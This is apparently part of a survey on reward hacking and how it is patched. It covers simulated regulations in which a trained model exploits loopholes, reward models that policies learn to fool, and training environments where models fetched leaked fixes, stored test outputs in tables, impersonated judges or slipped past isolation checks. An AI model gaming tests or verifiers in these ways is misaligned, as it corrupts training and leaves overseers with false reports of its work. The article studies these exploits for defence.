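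## Simulated regulations: a new rule after every loophole

A grader for coding tasks is a program, so a fixer can rewrite it and run it again. Regulations define success in ordinary language, and lawmakers usually repair them by adding more text. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* introduces SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems that grow in this way. In each one, a language model is trained to write plans, earns a reward for how well they turn out, and faces a new written rule after every loophole it exploits.

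Thirty-two of the environments are historical. The team took real regulations with known loopholes, removed the amendments that had closed the loopholes, and kept those amendments as an answer key. One environment covers a US rule that lets company insiders trade shares under plans they set up in advance. Another covers the "Texas two-step", in which a company moves its legal liabilities into a new subsidiary that then files for bankruptcy. Twenty synthetic environments contain loopholes that the team planted, and twenty fictional ones have the same loopholes in invented worlds. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 460*, mentions a fictional one where a hospital has become a "restoration sanctum".

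### The loop and its reward

The main model in training was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model from Alibaba. Its prompt contained the regulation, the scoring rules, every patch so far and an instruction to get a high score, with no mention of loopholes. In the airline ticket environment, for example, each dollar saved on the fare earned one point and reaching the destination earned fifty.

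In each iteration, the model wrote six plans in free text. Gemini 3 Flash then simulated the results by matching each plan to actions on a hidden list, working out the actions' consequences from hidden rules, and converting those consequences into points. The team fixed the actions and rules in advance because people and language models give inconsistent answers when asked directly how a plan would affect society.

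A plan that broke a patch, or that made no sense as a plan, received a reward of zero. Any other plan received

R = η + q

where η is 1 if the plan beat the best score so far in the run and 0.5 if it did not, and q is the plan's rank among the valid plans in its group, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Training then subtracted the group's average reward and made the plans above that average more likely.

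Suppose two of the six plans break a patch and the other four comply without setting a record. With evenly spaced ranks, the rewards are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.83, 1.17 and 1.5, and the average is 0.67. Training pushes the model hardest towards the highest-scoring plan that complies, even if it scores far lower than plans did before the patches, so the pressure to find the next-best option continues.

After each iteration, Gemini wrote a patch for every successful exploit, and the loop added these patches to the next prompt. The scoring rules and the simulated consequences never changed, so a forbidden action still earned the same score if the plan described it in a way that no patch covered.

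### Rediscovering real amendments

The model generated sixty plans per environment over ten iterations. The team compared this process with three searches that had the same budget but never updated the model's weights. One sampled all the plans in a single batch without patches, another repeatedly prompted the model with the growing list of patches, and the third made new plans by combining and altering earlier ones. In the table, recall is the share of real amendments whose loophole at least one plan exploited, and precision is the share of distinct plans that matched a real amendment.

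| Search on the 32 historical environments | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% |
| Single batch, no patches | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 42.81% | 79.32% |

Without weight updates, the model found fewer loopholes when it saw the patches than when it didn't, but with weight updates it found more. A regulator who tested patches only by prompting a fixed model would therefore overestimate how well they work.

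However, the advantage over a single batch was only 7.5 points, so the untrained model could already produce most of these ideas. The historical loopholes were also public knowledge, and the model may have remembered some of them. Memory is less useful in the fictional environments, where reinforcement learning still found 52.10% of the planted loopholes, but the single batch found 60.60%. The team argues that planted environments concentrate everything in one place, leaving little to discover after the first success, while real regulations have several weaknesses that interact. That could explain why training added little, but not why it did worse than the single batch. Clark found the models' high scores "totally unsurprising" because he regards the tasks as basically tests of capability.

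One plan from the airline environment combines several loopholes. It recommends "hidden city" tickets, where the traveller books a connecting flight and gets off at the connection because the longer trip is cheaper. The traveller brings only hand luggage, since checked bags would continue to the final stop, and keeps frequent flyer accounts off the booking, which makes the pattern harder for the airline to detect. The judge matched this plan to nine of the ten real amendments, though some of the matches seem generous. For instance, the judge counted the plan's advice to compare fuel surcharges as exploiting a gap in how airlines audit them.

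Gemini was also the judge, so the team compared its decisions with those of people with legal backgrounds. The current version of the paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. An earlier version reported 0.55, with annotators rejecting 12 of the 36 matches that Gemini accepted. Some false matches came from plans that simply obeyed a patch, such as one that removed pre-ticked consent boxes under European data protection law. The team notes that these don't inflate recall, because an earlier plan had already exploited the loophole. They would still inflate precision, so the 61% recall is probably more reliable than the 91% precision.

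### A hundred iterations

The team then extended training from 10 to 100 iterations in five historical environments. The table counts iterations from zero.

| Environment | Loopholes found | Patches added | Iteration with best score | Recall | Pass rate in last iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% | 17% |
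| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% | 0% |
| Pharmaceutical patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% | 0% |
| Credit card rewards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% | 0% |

Three environments reached their best score by iteration 12, and the other two by the halfway point. New loopholes kept accumulating after that, although the patches had made them less profitable. The team read the later plans and found that many used the same mechanism as earlier ones, in language that sounded more compliant with the patches.

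The team concludes that loopholes and patches don't settle into a stable state, but the pass rates complicate this conclusion. They probably measure the share of plans that complied with every patch. If so, none of the six plans complied at the end in four environments, and only one did in the fifth. When all six plans violate a patch, they all receive zero reward, which leaves nothing to learn from. The patches may have finally closed the profitable loopholes, or they may equally have forbidden so much that almost any plan would break one of them, much as some hardened code verifiers rejected every honest solution. SocioHack has no honest participant whose success could distinguish these cases.

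The team removes near-duplicate loopholes with a measure of textual similarity, so the same idea can count twice if the two wordings differ enough. The 64 pharmaceutical loopholes are therefore not necessarily 64 separate weaknesses in patent law.

### Patches that target the wording

The pharmaceutical environment is based on the Hatch–Waxman Act, the US law that governs how cheaper generic copies of a drug reach the market. When a brand-name manufacturer sues a generic competitor over a patent, the law can pause approval of the generic for 30 months. Manufacturers once used additional patents to obtain several of these pauses in a row. The first patch in the simulation allowed only one, and the next ones limited settlements in which the manufacturer pays a competitor to delay its product. Later patches capped the total period of exclusivity across new formulations of a drug, limited the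 number of lawsuits per drug, and restricted "product hopping", where a manufacturer moves patients to a slightly altered version before generics arrive.

All of these patches restrict ways of delaying competition, but delay remains valuable. According to *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, many of the generated patches addressed the visible terms of the score and left the mechanism of the exploit alone. For example, a manufacturer could comply with a cap on lawsuits per drug by bringing fewer suits that each last longer, or by relying on a variant that counts as a different drug. Either approach would still keep competitors out, which makes it a nearest unblocked strategy.

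A patch aimed at the mechanism might let regulators approve the generic even if a manufacturer had sued, so lawsuits would no longer delay approval automatically. But manufacturers with valid patents would lose that protection too, which gives lawmakers reason to prefer a narrower rule. Regulators may therefore patch the wording even when they understand the mechanism.

The simulated patches followed the order of real reforms. Congress limited manufacturers to a single stay per generic application in 2003, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that payments for delay could face antitrust scrutiny. The later patches resemble bills that Congress had not passed as of 2026. The team presents this as a sign that such a search can anticipate reform, but cautions that the order is only a tendency. However, Gemini wrote the patches, and it could simply have learned about these reforms and the debates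 around them from public documents.

### Survival under shared patches

In the main experiment, each search method faced a different sequence of patches, so the team also tested the methods' loopholes against a single shared sequence. They pooled the strategies from all the methods. In each of five rounds, they patched the most common loophole among the surviving strategies, then used Gemini to judge which strategies still worked under all the patches so far.

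Loopholes found by reinforcement learning survived much longer than those found by evolutionary search, even though both kinds needed about the same number of patches on average when the team considered each loophole separately. Many of the evolutionary strategies had looked independent but failed together as the shared patches accumulated.

The test favours methods whose strategies differ from the rest, because it always closes the most common loophole first. Another problem is that reinforcement learning had rewarded the model for plans that Gemini judged compliant, and Gemini also decided which plans survived the test. Some plans may have survived because they were persuasive to Gemini, which would exploit the judge rather than the regulation. A different judge, or lawyers, could have told these two kinds of exploit apart. The strategies in the pool were also fixed, so the test doesn't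 measure how well a model could adapt to the shared patches.

### Larger penalties and other defences

Regulators can also raise the penalties for bad outcomes. In the social media environment, a plan earns one point per thousand views, loses 10 points if the platform removes its content, and loses 100 if the platform suspends the account. The team multiplied such penalties by factors from 0 to 20 in all the historical environments and left the gains unchanged. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on recall. With penalties at 20 times their normal size, the model still found most of the historical loopholes.

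A loophole that complies with the rules may never trigger a penalty, in which case the penalty's size makes no difference. The reward formula may also have weakened the effect of larger penalties. It uses ranks, so a larger penalty matters only if it changes the order of the plans or stops one from setting a record. A model trained on the raw points might have responded more strongly.

The team tried several changes to the training method in three environments, where undefended training had an average recall of 0.70. Making the model's sampling much less random worked best, lowering average recall to 0.57. The other methods penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour, adjusted how varied its outputs were, or periodically discarded what it had learned, and their averages were between 0.63 and 0.73. Recall in each environment moves in steps of a tenth, so even the largest improvement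 amounts to about four amendments out of thirty, which could easily be noise. Less random sampling also works by making the model explore less, so the loopholes are still there for a model that explores more.

The model's own safeguards did little. It often refused when the team directly asked for a plan to game the rules, but almost never when told to maximise the score. When asked to review its own loopholes, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative.

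### One model as society, legislator and judge

Because Gemini simulated the consequences, wrote the patches and matched the plans to real amendments, an error in its interpretation of a regulation could affect all three. The team therefore treats the results as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as an estimate of economic damage. Real institutions also have courts and inspectors who can look past the wording of a rule to its purpose.

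The models being trained were small by 2026 standards. Four other open-weight models, the largest with 26 billion parameters, rediscovered between 46% and 52% of the amendments, so the behaviour is probably not peculiar to one model. The team did not test the leading closed models or agents that can use tools.

A better patch writer might have changed the outcome. The team judged the generated patches to be enforceable and narrowly targeted, but only moderately good at closing the wider family of exploits. An experienced regulator, or a stronger model told to identify the common mechanism first, could write broader patches. The experiment also kept the scoring rules fixed, so it never tested a patch that changed what the simulated institution rewards. It therefore shows that narrow written prohibitions work badly while the incentive remains, but not that patching regulations fails in general.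 It also isn't clear whether the patch writer or the exploiter would gain more if both used stronger models.

### Auditing a rule before it takes effect

The team suggests that regulators could run the same loop on a draft rule to look for loopholes before anyone can profit from them. In the historical environments, the search recovered more than half of the amendments, many of which were written only after real exploitation. The team grouped 781 strategies into 167 patterns, 23 of which appeared in more than one area of regulation. Such patterns could become a checklist of weak points, including thresholds, definitions and per-entity limits. The team adds that legal experts would have to verify every proposed loophole.

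This use seems sensible, since even a narrow search can find something worth fixing. However, the long run on the NBA salary cap found only 12 loopholes and missed 70% of the historical ones. No plan passed in its last iteration, so a league that relied on that run could have wrongly concluded that the rule was sound.

Different searches also concentrate on different weaknesses. About half of the labels that the judge gave to loopholes from reinforcement learning were for evading thresholds, and only about 1% were for exploiting unequal information. When the team asked the model directly for loopholes and had it reason step by step, the share for unequal information was about 45%. Evolutionary search often found ways to technically circumvent the rules, while reinforcement learning rarely did. Some of the directly requested loopholes were vague, so the shares don't measure how many real weaknesses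 each method found. But they suggest that patches written against one search would leave open many of the loopholes found by the others.

A regulator could measure such gaps by planting flaws for the auditor to find. For *Legal Zero-Days* (2025), expert lawyers altered existing legislation so that it still looked plausible but no longer worked as intended. In one case, small changes to the definitions greatly narrowed the obligations and safeguards in the rest of the law. Each altered law typically took 3 to 10 hours of expert time. Because the flaws are new, a model cannot find them by remembering past amendments, and the share it misses gives some indication of how much it would overlook in a real draft.

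## Learned reward models: retraining on the exploits of the policy

For tasks such as comforting a patient or writing a story, nobody can write down a rule or a test that captures a good answer, so developers train a neural network, called the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model then scores the answers of the language model in training, which researchers call the policy. Unlike a law, a reward model has no readable clause that a developer could reword to close a loophole. The usual patch is to label the policy's new answers and retrain the reward model.

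The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. The network gives each answer a score r, and the standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A one-point lead corresponds to a probability of 73%, and a three-point lead to 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

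The reward model can therefore learn only from the kinds of answer that someone collected. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training pairs, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length. The policy then writes longer and longer answers until it passes the point where extra words help, and the reward model has no training data there to correct its scores. *CoRe* (2026), a study of video generators, similarly attributes the problem mainly to the reward model's lack of supervision on the new kinds of output that optimization leads to.

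### The rise and fall of the true score

Measuring this effect requires a true score, and human labels are expensive. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model instead of human labellers and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those pairs, and then optimized policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell.

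For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. The constant α describes the early gain, and β how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. The formula puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a smaller β means a later peak. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. Penalizing movement away from the starting model had only the effect of stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

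Gao and colleagues also estimated how much retraining would help. Suppose developers split the same total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a freshly trained reward model, and α and β stay constant. The final gold score then increases by β d log k. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each further round helps less.

### Four rounds of retraining

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran this cycle for four rounds, again with a gold model in place of people. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and the gold model labelled them. The team trained a new reward model on the labels and then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million, which is tiny by current standards.

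Retraining helped a great deal. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed above zero even past that point for policies that restarted from the original model. Each round narrowed the gap between proxy and gold scores, but the gains shrank after about three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained in every design.

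Keeping the preference data from every round worked best. Training only on the newest data did worse, probably more because there was less of it than because the reward model forgot its earlier patches. A sample of the same size that mixed old and new rounds did only slightly better than the newest data alone.

The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. The most reliable method was to discard the trained policy after each round and start again from the original. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, even with a better reward model. Its average gold score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds.

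Each restarted policy was an adaptive attacker because it began a new search against the patched reward model. But every policy used the same small model and training method, so the experiment does not show how the final reward model would fare against a different optimizer.

### Retraining on deliberate attacks

Developers can also train a policy specifically to find a reward model's errors. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) rewarded an attacker for answers that the target reward model scored above average and a second reward model scored very low. The attacks were often crude. One leading reward model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation. Human judges confirmed 79% to 100% of the attacks on these three models.

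The team then added about 1,000 attacks to a reward model's training data as rejected answers, retrained it from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, and they stopped. They then tested the hardened model with ordinary policy training, which they had not used to harden it. Policies trained on it stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on a standard reward model.

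So the hardening carried over to a different objective, but adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks were too alike and the reward model overfitted to them. The attacker also gets little reward for an answer that both reward models overrate, so it tends to miss such answers.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to act as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. The policy's score on MindEval, an external benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39 while the reward kept rising.

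The team collected about 15,000 pairs in which one reply showed a known exploit and the other did not, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and retrained the reward model. A new policy exploited the retrained model too, mostly in different ways. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, so this standard check did not show how well either version would hold up under optimization. The repair may have been weaker than necessary because the team picked the "good" replies partly by their high scores from the old reward model. The new pairs therefore added no fresh human judgement and may have reinforced errors that nobody had listed yet.

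Baldo and colleagues had more success when they left the reward model unchanged and patched the reward during training. Every five steps, a larger language model read 32 of the policy's answers with their scores and could add one written penalty for a behaviour that the reward model seemed to favour. Each penalty that applied to an answer lowered its reward by half a point, and the system dropped penalties that no longer applied to any sampled answer. The MindEval score averaged 3.84 late in training, compared with 3.39 without penalties. The model that wrote the penalties had also graded the benchmark, but the lead was similar with a different grader, 4.05 to 3.59.

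The method can penalise a behaviour only after it has become visible. Replies beginning with "Okay" spread as they had before until a penalty explicitly targeted them.

### Adversarial Reward Auditing

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train an attacker and a detector against each other while the reward model stays frozen. The attacker, called the hacker, is a language model that maximises

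R + λ log A − β KL

R is the reward model's score. A is the detector's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine rather than an exploit. The last term penalises drift from the starting model, which keeps the hacker from producing nonsense. With the team's setting of λ = 0.5, an answer that the detector rates at 0.9 loses about 0.05 points, and one rated at 0.1 loses about 1.15.

The detector, called the auditor, is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activity as well as learning from examples. Its examples of genuine answers are the ones people preferred in the original data. Choosing examples of exploits is harder, since the hacker sometimes earns a high score honestly. The team therefore gives each of the hacker's answers a suspicion score:

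S = (1 − C) × G

G measures how far the hacker's answer outscores the preferred one, as a multiple of the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C measures whether the hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in the same internal direction as the preferred answer does. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 2 and the hacker's answer 4, then G is 2. With a C of 0.25, the suspicion score S is 1.5. An answer gets a high S if it earns a lot of extra reward in an unusual way.

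The auditor and the hacker then take turns. At first the auditor updates once for every five hacker updates, and later only when the hacker is fooling it. A store of old exploits that the auditor still misses helps keep it from forgetting them.

In the second stage, the team freezes the auditor and trains a new policy on the gated reward R × A^γ, where A is the auditor's rating and γ is 2 or 3 depending on the task. In a test on answers that the reward model had all scored highly, the auditor's average rating was 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, an answer rated 0.89 keeps about 79% of its reward, and one rated 0.21 keeps about 4%.

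The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, one of three models tested. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means hardcoding outputs or tampering with tests.

| | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Bukharin and colleagues' method | Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
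| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

With the auditor, helpfulness was slightly lower than under ordinary training (78.6 compared with 79.2), and the pass rate on held-out coding tests was slightly higher.

Beigi and colleagues contrast the auditor's continuous checks with retraining the reward model, which they describe as a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. But the auditor had also stopped learning by the time the policy trained, and both defences used the hacker's answers. The auditor's advantage therefore more likely comes from its access to the reward model's internal activity, or from how the gate works, than from keeping up with the policy.

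The auditor did face a policy it had not trained with, but that policy was a weaker attacker than the hacker. When Beigi and colleagues trained a hacker on the gated reward, which the policy optimizes, the hacker's yield of verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44. They did not train a new hacker to evade the finished auditor, which would show whether the auditor had overfitted to the old hacker.

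Their tests across tasks suggest that it might have. An auditor trained on sycophancy was fairly good at recognising padded answers but little better than chance at recognising code gaming. When this auditor was the gate, code gaming fell only from 61.3% to 48.2%, whereas it fell to 19.6% with an auditor trained on code gaming.

### A stronger verifier that stays fixed

Before retraining a reward model as the policy changes, a developer could try a better fixed one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for each prompt. A language model, the verifier, decides which criteria an answer meets. The team trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions with either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On medical questions,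 the weak verifier agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of criteria and the strong one on 92%.

With the weak verifier, the policy's score on HealthBench, an external medical benchmark, peaked at 0.293 at step 200. By step 450, the policy had lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong verifier, the score kept rising until the last checkpoint, where it reached 0.316. Training ended there, so the score might have peaked later.

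The team also measured what share of the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit were rejected by the whole panel. This share rose from 39% to 65% during training for the weak verifier on medical questions, but stayed between 15% and 21% for the strong one. The strong verifier made about a seventh as many errors, but the types of error, such as giving full credit for half of a two-part requirement, occurred in nearly the same proportions.

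A better verifier cannot fix a flawed rubric. Judges who used the rubric preferred the policy trained with the strong verifier to the original model, while judges without the rubric preferred the original. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. Rubrics mostly reward answers for including content, and the policy had learned to include it.

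### A critic that trains with the policy

Debate training keeps the judge fixed and adds a critic that improves with the policy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* on competition-style mathematics problems, where they could check solutions against the true answers without using those answers in training. One model learns both to write solutions as the generator and to argue that they are wrong as the critic. The judge, a weaker frozen model, votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes favour the generator, the generator earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.

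Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less reliable. With a critic, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% for training on the true answers.

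Some of this stability may come from slower training. Debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the generator's solutions, so the policy had less chance to overoptimize. Slower training would not easily explain the higher peak, though. In preliminary runs, frozen critics did no better than no critic, so Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to train alongside the generator. They saw no clear cycling between strategies, but they compared only checkpoints close together in training.

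The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but also prevented detailed explanations. When the team weakened the judge, the critic often bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution it was attacking. Kenton and colleagues expect a critic to hack the judge unless developers restrict the players. The word limit patches one exploit, and a stronger critic might find another within 150 words.

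### Where the defender gets its information

A defender needs outside information as well as the ability to change. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, consider a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and possibly some wrong ones. The training record, which contains the prompts, answers and verdicts, would be the same whether all the accepted answers were correct or some were exploits, so no monitor that relies on the record alone can tell these cases apart. Nor can any adjustment based only on the record guarantee fewer exploits without also risking correct answers. They show that outside checks on some of the accepted answers can remove this limit.

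The proof concerns the worst case, and a monitor with some knowledge of the world can often do better. When Baldo and colleagues trained a policy to write stories, almost all of them came to contain the word "galactic". A language model can recognise that as a fault without an audit. But the proof explains why an update is not enough if it relies on the same flawed judgement. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other can settle into reward hacking that is just better hidden.

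Wolf and colleagues' retraining worked in a favourable setting, since the gold model labelled every new pair and its labels were correct by definition. Human labellers make mistakes, and a policy can learn to exploit those too. In debate, the new information comes from the critic's own mathematical ability, which helps only as long as pointing out real errors is the easiest way to win.

The evidence favours a defender that is updated during training over a frozen reward model, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of updating. Baldo and colleagues' penalties, for example, also added the judgement of a larger model. A run with all the penalties in force from the first step would help separate the two effects.

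A reward model that is retrained against an attacking policy becomes frozen once a developer reuses its final version to train another model. Bukharin et al. and Beigi et al. both tested this by training a new policy on the final reward model, and their defences held up fairly well. But the new policy started from the same model as the attacker in both studies, so neither tested the finished defence against a stronger optimizer.

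## Training frontier models: repairing environments while the model learns

Companies that train leading models run reinforcement learning on a large mixture of tasks, each with its own environment of files, tools and a verifier. The model in training is also an exploiter, and it grows stronger during the run, unlike the fixed hackers used to harden the coding benchmarks. Developers therefore search for flaws both before and during training, and sometimes have to discard part of a run.

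### Screening before the run

Xiaomi's team had seen its models cheat in early experiments, often on tasks that involved fixing an existing software project. These projects are public, and someone has usually published the real fix. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a model that was supposed to fix a bug in pytest, a Python testing tool, but instead installed a newer release and read the corrected source. In other projects, models downloaded the repaired file from GitHub or looked up the discussion where the developers had posted their change.

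The team removed build logs, leftover patches and caches that could reveal an answer. It also deleted all project history after each task's starting point and blocked network access. The hack agent searched the environments after this cleanup and still found many routes that the team had not seen in training and that the cleanup did not cover.

The screening ended when this agent found nothing more. During training, a separate grading model compared groups of attempts at the same coding task and set the reward to zero when it confirmed that an attempt relied on a leaked answer. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training for both models in the family. Each training step included about 25,000 attempts, so even 1% would be 250 hacks per step. The confirmed share excludes hacks that the grading model failed to confirm.

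The low share doesn't isolate the effect of the screening either. Before reinforcement learning, the team had trained the models on examples in which MiMo recognised its own cheating and corrected it. That training and the zeroed rewards would both reduce cheating even in an environment with many exploitable flaws.

Evidence from outside the company is less favourable. Xiaomi published some of its environments, and *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes using them to train a different model. In 519 of the 2,698 coding tasks, about a fifth, the finished implementation was still in the sandbox, on the main branch of the project's version history, where the model could simply read it. Xiaomi's cleanup was meant to remove this kind of leak.

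The published tasks may not be the ones that the hack agent screened, and the leak could have entered when the team prepared them for release, so this is not a clear case of overfitting to the exploiter. But anyone who relied on the hack agent's clean result to train a model on the published environments would have used hundreds of tasks that included the answer.

### 305 repairs in one run

Zarov and colleagues trained Avalon-M1-Mini, a 120-billion-parameter model that works as an organisation. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others, and they all share the reward. The team audited its 147 environments before training, but discovered many kinds of flaw only when the model exploited them.

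Every one to three days, the team examined 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. They searched for commands that read grading files or fetched code from public sites. They also looked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually meant that a constant answer earned it. For the three best sessions in each environment, they reconstructed the submission and checked what it did.

By the end, Zarov and colleagues had merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. The table shows their categories of reward hack, and one environment can appear in several rows.

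| Flaw | How it paid | Usual fix | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference leakage | Feedback, error messages or metadata revealed the expected answer | Report only correctness, scores and counts | 60 |
| Constant answers | A fixed reply, such as "error", earned much of the score | Give credit only for beating chance | 16 |
| Delegation | A program meant to be written from scratch called an existing one | Check the source and the build | 15 |
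| Recoverable solutions | The answer was in mounted files, project history or online | Add tests only at grading, cut the history, restrict the network | 14 |
| Reward design | Extra tool calls raised the reward, or passive play did as well as active play | Reward only the final result and compare it with passive play | 11 |
| Lookup tables | The submission stored outputs for the public test programs | Generate new programs for each build | 2 |

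The most common flaw was easy to exploit. In SWE-rebench V2, a public set of software repair tasks, every failed submission returned the names of the hidden tests. Giving the same answer to every input was a similarly simple exploit. In one environment, the task was to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code format, and a program that printed "error" for every input received 75% of the best honest score. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended with exactly that score.

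Many of the 305 fixes were unrelated to exploits. In 49 environments, failures ended sessions early, and another 34 graded answers wrongly or contained broken tasks. Such faults still distort training, because a model that receives a zero for correct work learns to avoid that work. Another category, of 23 environments, included defences that had blocked honest programs. The loops that harden coding benchmarks have the same problem, and here too the developers had to measure it in real sessions.

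### Where the hack went next

After some repairs, the model exploited the environment in a different way. OpenSWE, another set of software repair tasks, came with the full history of each project, including the real fix. The team removed the later history. In one audit after that change, 24 of 66 sessions fetched the project or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, and the others scored 0.05.

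The team couldn't always cut off the network entirely, because some environments download software during setup. It wrote rules about which addresses a session could contact, and tightened them before the model's first command. A registry that supplies ordinary software packages may also supply a later version of the project under repair, so the rules had to exclude that project and its copies by name. Each patch blocked one place where the answer was stored, and the nearest unblocked strategy was to get it from another place.

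In a second case, the team had written a patch in advance. The task was to build a C compiler, and the sandbox contained the test programs and gcc, a standard compiler that could produce the right outputs. The team expected models to store those outputs in a table, so the grader also used copies of the programs with different variable names and spacing.

One agent converted each program into a form that ignored names and spacing, then stored gcc's output for each form in a table. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. The team then made deeper changes to the programs, such as adding redundant parentheses and writing constants differently, and the table failed on 98.6% of them.

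That percentage comes from replaying an old exploit, and an agent trained against the deeper alterations might learn to undo those too. Zarov and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they call freshly generated programs the only complete fix.

The third case shows why they changed their approach. A model had to write a Redis server, a kind of fast database, in Rust, but its Rust program only started a server written in Python. An isolation tool should have prevented this, but it had never worked in that sandbox, and the grader had silently run every submission without it. Other submissions copied an existing library under a new name, or were compilers that called gcc, an existing compiler, to do the compiling.

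The team began checking how a program was made before running it, rather than banning each of these tricks. The checks cover which source the program used, what it linked to, and whether it could start other programs. Their rule is to "close the property, not the symptom". The property here is that the program was written from scratch in the required language, and every trick in this family violates it.

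The same reasoning led them to keep reference answers and network controls outside the sandbox, as Zeng and colleagues did when they moved the grader for terminal tasks. One known gap is that some integrity checks still use tools inside the sandbox, and agents could evade these checks by replacing several of the tools in a coordinated way. The team had not seen this happen and expected its external logs to reveal it. Leaving the gap open seems reasonable for a model of this strength, but that judgment depends on what the current exploiter has been able to do.

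The 305 repairs addressed problems exposed by one policy, its auditors and ordinary breakdowns. That count doesn't indicate how many exploits a different model would find in the repaired environments. It does show how many problems can survive an audit before training, which makes it hard to defend screening environments once and then leaving them alone.

### A broad patch that held

A patch to a language-model judge can also target a general property. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which agents operate a simulated phone with email, calendar, shopping and other apps. Its verifier compares every action that changes something on the phone with a list of expected actions. Details such as the identity of an email must match exactly, while a language model judges whether free text has the right meaning.

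The team also used this verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning. In search tasks, the agent's only graded action is its final message to the user, so most of the reward depends on the judge. The agent learned to fill that message with increasingly complicated strings of code, which overwhelmed the judge. When asked to find the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user, for example, it replied with convoluted conditional statements that named nobody, and the judge accepted the answer.

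Froger and colleagues added the same check on message style to every task. It stopped the exploit, and they saw no further reward hacking in their follow-up experiments. A plausible reason is that correct answers to search questions are nearly always short, ordinary messages, so a style rule excludes many strange outputs but hardly restricts honest agents.

Still, the patch held only for those experiments. The check also relies on a language model, and a rule about style cannot stop a well-written message that is wrong. The verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 benchmark attempts by various models. Like the accuracy checks on learned reward models, that figure does not measure how the verifier would perform against a policy that has trained on it for a long time.
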